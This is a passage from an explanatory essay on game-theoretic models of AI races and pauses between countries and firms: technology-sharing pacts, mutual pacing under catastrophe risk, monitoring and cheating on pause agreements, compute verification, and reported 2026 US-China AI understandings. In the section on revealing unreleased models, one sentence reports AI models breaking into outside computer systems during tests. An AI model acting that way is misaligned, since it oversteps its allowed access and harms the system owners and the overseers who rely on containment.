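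Whether both states prefer this pact to a race depends on how far ahead the leader is. In one example, both accept if the leader is two discoveries ahead. If it is only one ahead, the follower has a good enough chance of winning to refuse. If it is three or more ahead, the leader is so likely to win that it won't share. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. It appears when basic AI is moderately valuable. When basic AI is worth little, a follower that is far enough behind will give up the race. When it is worth a great deal, at least one state refuses the pact whatever the size of the lead.

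Narrowing the prize gap makes racing less attractive in most of the earlier models, but in this one it can remove the leader's reason to share the gains in exchange for restraint. In the example, the winner gains 1 in each later period and the loser loses 4. If the loser lost only 1, the follower would accept the pact at any distance, but the leader would always refuse because losing would no longer be bad enough to justify sharing. Both states would then do research for its immediate benefits.

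Cash often can't replace shared technology in this bargain. If Arden pays Brill to stop research, Arden's lead grows until Brill is no longer a threat and Arden has no reason to keep paying. Brill can foresee this, so it would resume racing while it still had a chance. Arden can foresee that too, so the two may never make a deal. Shared technology keeps Brill close enough to rejoin the race if Arden breaks its promise. Payments can still work if discoveries are rare, because the lead then grows slowly.

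The pact can hold even with some secrecy. A follower that does hidden research might overtake the leader, but it has to pay for the research, and an accident would reveal the cheating. If transformative AI is far off, or accidents are common and damaging, cheating may not be worthwhile.

### The nuclear precedent

The closest historical example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that the treaty should ban the transfer of nuclear weapons technology. Countries without the bomb objected to a permanent division between those that had it and those that didn't. Several of them were thought capable of building one within a decade, so the superpowers added provisions on sharing civilian nuclear technology. Around 40 countries can now build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them.

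The treaty does not fully explain why countries held back from building nuclear weapons. Stafford and Trager note that some countries were also protected by a nuclear-armed ally, and that one scholar denies the United States ever saw the treaty as a trade. Several studies find that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek or acquire weapons, although one of them also finds that joining the treaty made a weapons programme less likely.

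Another problem with the comparison is that China is only about six to eight months behind the United States in AI. The treaty let the superpowers keep their weapons and committed weaker countries to go without them, and China would have to accept the weaker country's part in a similar pact. The model measures leads in discoveries, not months, so it can't show whether a lead of that length is too short, too long or about right.

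### What sharing might not solve

Shared technology can strengthen a rival, and the risk is probably greater for AI than for nuclear power. A power station needs different fuel and equipment from a bomb, whereas a model that writes good software can also help with hacking and AI research. A leading country could let other countries use its model without handing it over, but they could still train their own systems on its answers.

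Promises to share gains are also hardest to enforce when the gains are largest. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a company with a vast windfall might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it. A country that has won the race would have even less to fear from a court. Stafford and Trager's pact avoids this problem only because the leader promises less. The leader keeps the final discovery, and the follower still suffers the loss of coming second.

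Money also doesn't replace military advantage. The windfall model assumes that the winner can divide the prize and that its parts are interchangeable, which is true of profits but not of the power to defeat an enemy. Sharing could still help if only part of the prize is military. In Abraham and colleagues' game, the original prize gap is 60, and countries stop preferring to race alone when it falls below 50. If 20 of the 60 is income and 40 is security, sharing the income equally reduces the gap to 40, so countries no longer prefer to race alone. If only 5 is income, equal sharing leaves a gap of 55, and they still do.

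### When mutual restraint is stable

If the danger is great enough, rivals may hold back without any payment. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can each advance at any speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (a race). Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed, g, that is slower than racing. A disaster can happen only while the more advanced firm's technology is ahead of safety knowledge. Two equally advanced firms can therefore avoid all risk by advancing together at speed g, a strategy they call pacing.

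A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own technology advances and shrink at rate β as its rival's does. What the firms do depends on the danger of racing, expressed as a constant rate of disaster:

- below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is stable and lasting restraint is not
- between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are stable
- above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and racing is not

The factor 1 − g is how much faster a firm moves when it races than when it paces. If both firms speed up, each one's profits grow by α − β for each unit of extra progress, because its rival's progress cancels part of the benefit. Both prefer pacing together when the danger outweighs that growth. A firm whose rival will race regardless would instead give up the full α for each unit of progress it lost by slowing down.

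With α at 2, β at 1 and g at 0.5, the two limits are 0.5 and 1. If g, the rate at which safety knowledge advances, rises to 0.9, the limits fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so restraint becomes possible at much lower levels of danger. Stronger competition for profits, represented by a higher β, has a more mixed effect. If β rises to 1.5 while g stays at 0.5, the lower limit falls to 0.25 and the upper one stays at 1. Restraint is possible in more cases because mutual racing is less profitable, but racing is just as stable as before. The outcome therefore depends on what each firm expects the other to do over a wider range of danger levels.

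Pacing requires the leading firm to give up its lead. In the model, the leader slows or pauses while the follower races to catch up, and the two then advance together. The leader accepts this because its restraint brings lasting safety. American officials who want both safety and a permanent lead would not accept it. If safety knowledge is too far behind, the model's leader won't wait either, and races forever.

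Hidden capabilities make restraint harder. Suppose each firm can see its rival's models only when the rival releases them, after a fixed delay. A firm that secretly speeds up gains a lead of (1 − g) times the delay before its rival can react. If g is 0.5 and the delay is six months, the lead equals three months of progress at racing speed. The firm keeps this lead even if its rival then races too.

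When danger is in the middle range, firms can therefore sustain pacing only if the delay is short enough. Raising the danger from 0.75 to 0.9 more than doubles the longest delay at which they can sustain it, assuming that α is 2, β is 1, g is 0.5, future profits are discounted at a rate of 3, and the danger is constant whenever technology is ahead of safety. When danger is above this range, firms can sustain pacing however long the delay is.

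Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from revealing their unreleased AI models, for instance to outside evaluators such as METR. The case for doing so may be stronger than their analysis implies. They assume that unreleased models cause no harm, but in 2026 several companies' models broke into outside computer systems during tests.

### Why an agreement may have a deadline

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two countries that agree to stop making their AI more capable but continue safety research. The follower is six months behind. If only the leader stopped, the follower would need 12 months to catch up. Gan takes both figures from an AI Futures Project scenario and calculates that they are consistent if the follower initially gets about 81% of its progress from the leader's discoveries. A leader that has stopped produces nothing new to copy, so the follower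 slows down as it gets closer.

While both countries respect a pause, the gap in capability between them doesn't change. But in the model, computing power keeps doubling every six months, so a secret programme that starts later will advance faster. The longer the pause lasts, the less time the leader has to discover such a programme and respond.

To deter cheating, each country needs a good enough chance of catching the other in time. In Gan's main example, a country gets 2.5 if both keep the agreement, 3.2 if it cheats successfully and 1 if both race. A cheater whose rival finds out in time also gets 1, because the rival restarts its own programme. Cheating therefore leaves a country worse off on average if the chance of being caught in time is at least 32%. The less time there is to catch a cheater, the more monitoring it takes to reach that figure.

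| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring | Value of the agreement after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

Each country will keep paying for monitoring only while the agreement is worth more than a race, which is worth 1. In this example, that is true through month 18.9. If monitoring costs half as much, the countries can sustain cooperation through month 31.8. The model's range ends there because the planned pause lasts 36 months and a cheater would no longer have time to catch up before the scheduled restart. If monitoring costs twice as much, they never agree. Delays also shorten cooperation, so a leader that needs two months to restart its programme can support the agreement only through month 10.9.

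Gan calls these numbers illustrative and says there is no evidence to guide how much value countries place on survival and control. Other assumptions give very different dates. In the main example, the chance of catastrophe if both countries race is 40%, but in the underlying scenario it is 80%. With the scenario's risks, a country would at first fear a race too much to restart, so its threat to restart wouldn't deter anyone. Safety research makes the threat believable after about six months, and cooperation can then be sustained only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

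A 32% chance of discovery also means that a country that cheated would succeed about two times in three. If governments insisted on a 90% chance of catching a cheater in time, monitoring would cost about 5.2 from the start, while each country would gain only 1.5 from the agreement. They would not sign even if monitoring cost half as much.

A mutual pause reduces risk more if the first country to finish can end the danger from the other's AI. In that case, a 24-month pause cuts the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 7%. If both countries continue until they finish, the chance falls only from 99% to 79%, mostly because the follower does less safety research. An agreement that also required the follower to match the leader's safety research would help, and would extend cooperation in the main example to month 25.5.

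### Why equal countries have less time

A close contest leaves little time to respond. Suppose Brill is still six months behind but has as much computing power as Arden and relies entirely on its own research. It can then catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, so deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. No agreement is possible at the main example's prices, though one could at least begin if prices were half as high.

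If the countries are also equally capable, any secret progress immediately puts the cheater ahead, so an agreement can work only if a small lead isn't decisive. If a decisive lead equals the progress a full-speed programme makes in its first 12 months, cooperation can be sustained until month 12.4. If it equals only the first six months' progress, cooperation can never be sustained.

Unequal expected shares can also shorten an agreement. Gan's main example assumes that each country would get half of the control over AI in a race, and that a pause preserves those shares. If the leader instead expected 55%, the follower would gain less from cooperating and have more reason to cheat, and the last workable date would move from month 18.9 to month 10.8. A lead in capability therefore allows more time, but the follower still needs to expect a reasonable share of the gains.

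This puts technology sharing in conflict with a pause. Sharing discoveries can persuade a follower to hold back, but in Gan's model it also helps the follower catch up. Halving the flow of discoveries from leader to follower would lengthen the response time from 12 months to 14.9. Sharing revenue or access to finished products would probably interfere less with a pause than sharing research methods.

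### How a country could check its rival

In Gan's model, countries can buy monitoring at a fixed price. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes what monitoring would involve. Countries would ban training runs above a certain amount of computing power, move large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres and track new chips as they left the factory. They would also restrict some research and let one another verify all of this.

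Several conditions currently favour such a scheme. Most AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, and a small number of factories make nearly all the advanced chips. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, which are hard to hide. Running a finished model takes only a few, so stopping countries from training a dangerous model is much easier than stopping them from using one they already have, and no country could prove that it had deleted every copy.

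The conditions for an agreement could get worse. Smuggled chips leave few records, and governments may refuse to let inspectors into military data centres. If countries don't trust the monitoring equipment, they might have to switch off their chips, losing the economic benefits, and let a rival's inspectors confirm that the chips are off.

Better algorithms also limit how long controls on chips alone can work. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At the slowest rate, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 11,000 in two years. At the fastest, it would take fewer than 30, and inspectors would have little hope of finding them. The scheme therefore has to limit research as well as chips, although research is harder to observe.

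Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Someone less worried about that might accept a cheaper scheme that misses some violations. But even a modest agreement to slow down would require much of the same information about chips and training.

### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

The leaders of the United States and China discussed AI at two meetings in the autumn of 2026. After Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September, both governments published what they had agreed. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November. The American wording, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026),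 is nearly the same but calls AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term.

The two leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish minimum guardrails and discussed superintelligence without defining it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then told CNBC that they had also agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that neither side has explained how this would work.

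| Reported agreement | In a published text? | Can the other side check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on risks and benefits | Yes, from both governments | Yes, by whether meetings take place |
| Channel for AI incidents | Yes, from both governments | It can test the line, but not whether its rival reports every incident |
| Humans involved in military decisions | Known from Bessent's remarks | Hardly, without access to military systems |
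| Minimum guardrails | No details | No |

None of this limits how fast either country develops AI. A government could keep humans in charge of its weapons and still race to build more capable models. The September text on AI doesn't mention chip counts, inspections, notice of large training runs or any response to cheating, so it lacks the monitoring that Gan's agreement depends on. It also doesn't require either country to reveal unreleased models. The White House Accord's outside audits cover only American companies.

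There was no sign of benefit sharing either. The new American limits on China's access to chips took effect on the day the leaders met in Shenzhen. The limits could allow the United States more time to respond to a secret Chinese programme, but they also give China more reason to doubt that it would get a fair share of the gains under a pause.

Regular talks could still build the trust that restraint needs in a coordination game, though reassurance alone wouldn't produce restraint in a prisoner's dilemma. An incident channel could help in either game by stopping one government from mistaking an accident for an attack, but the published text doesn't specify who will run it or which incidents a government must report.

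Exchanging lists of their largest AI data centres would be a more demanding test. Each government could compare the other's list with its own intelligence and records of chip sales. The exchange would show whether either was willing to reveal something its rival could check, though it would not prove that a country had stopped training new models.
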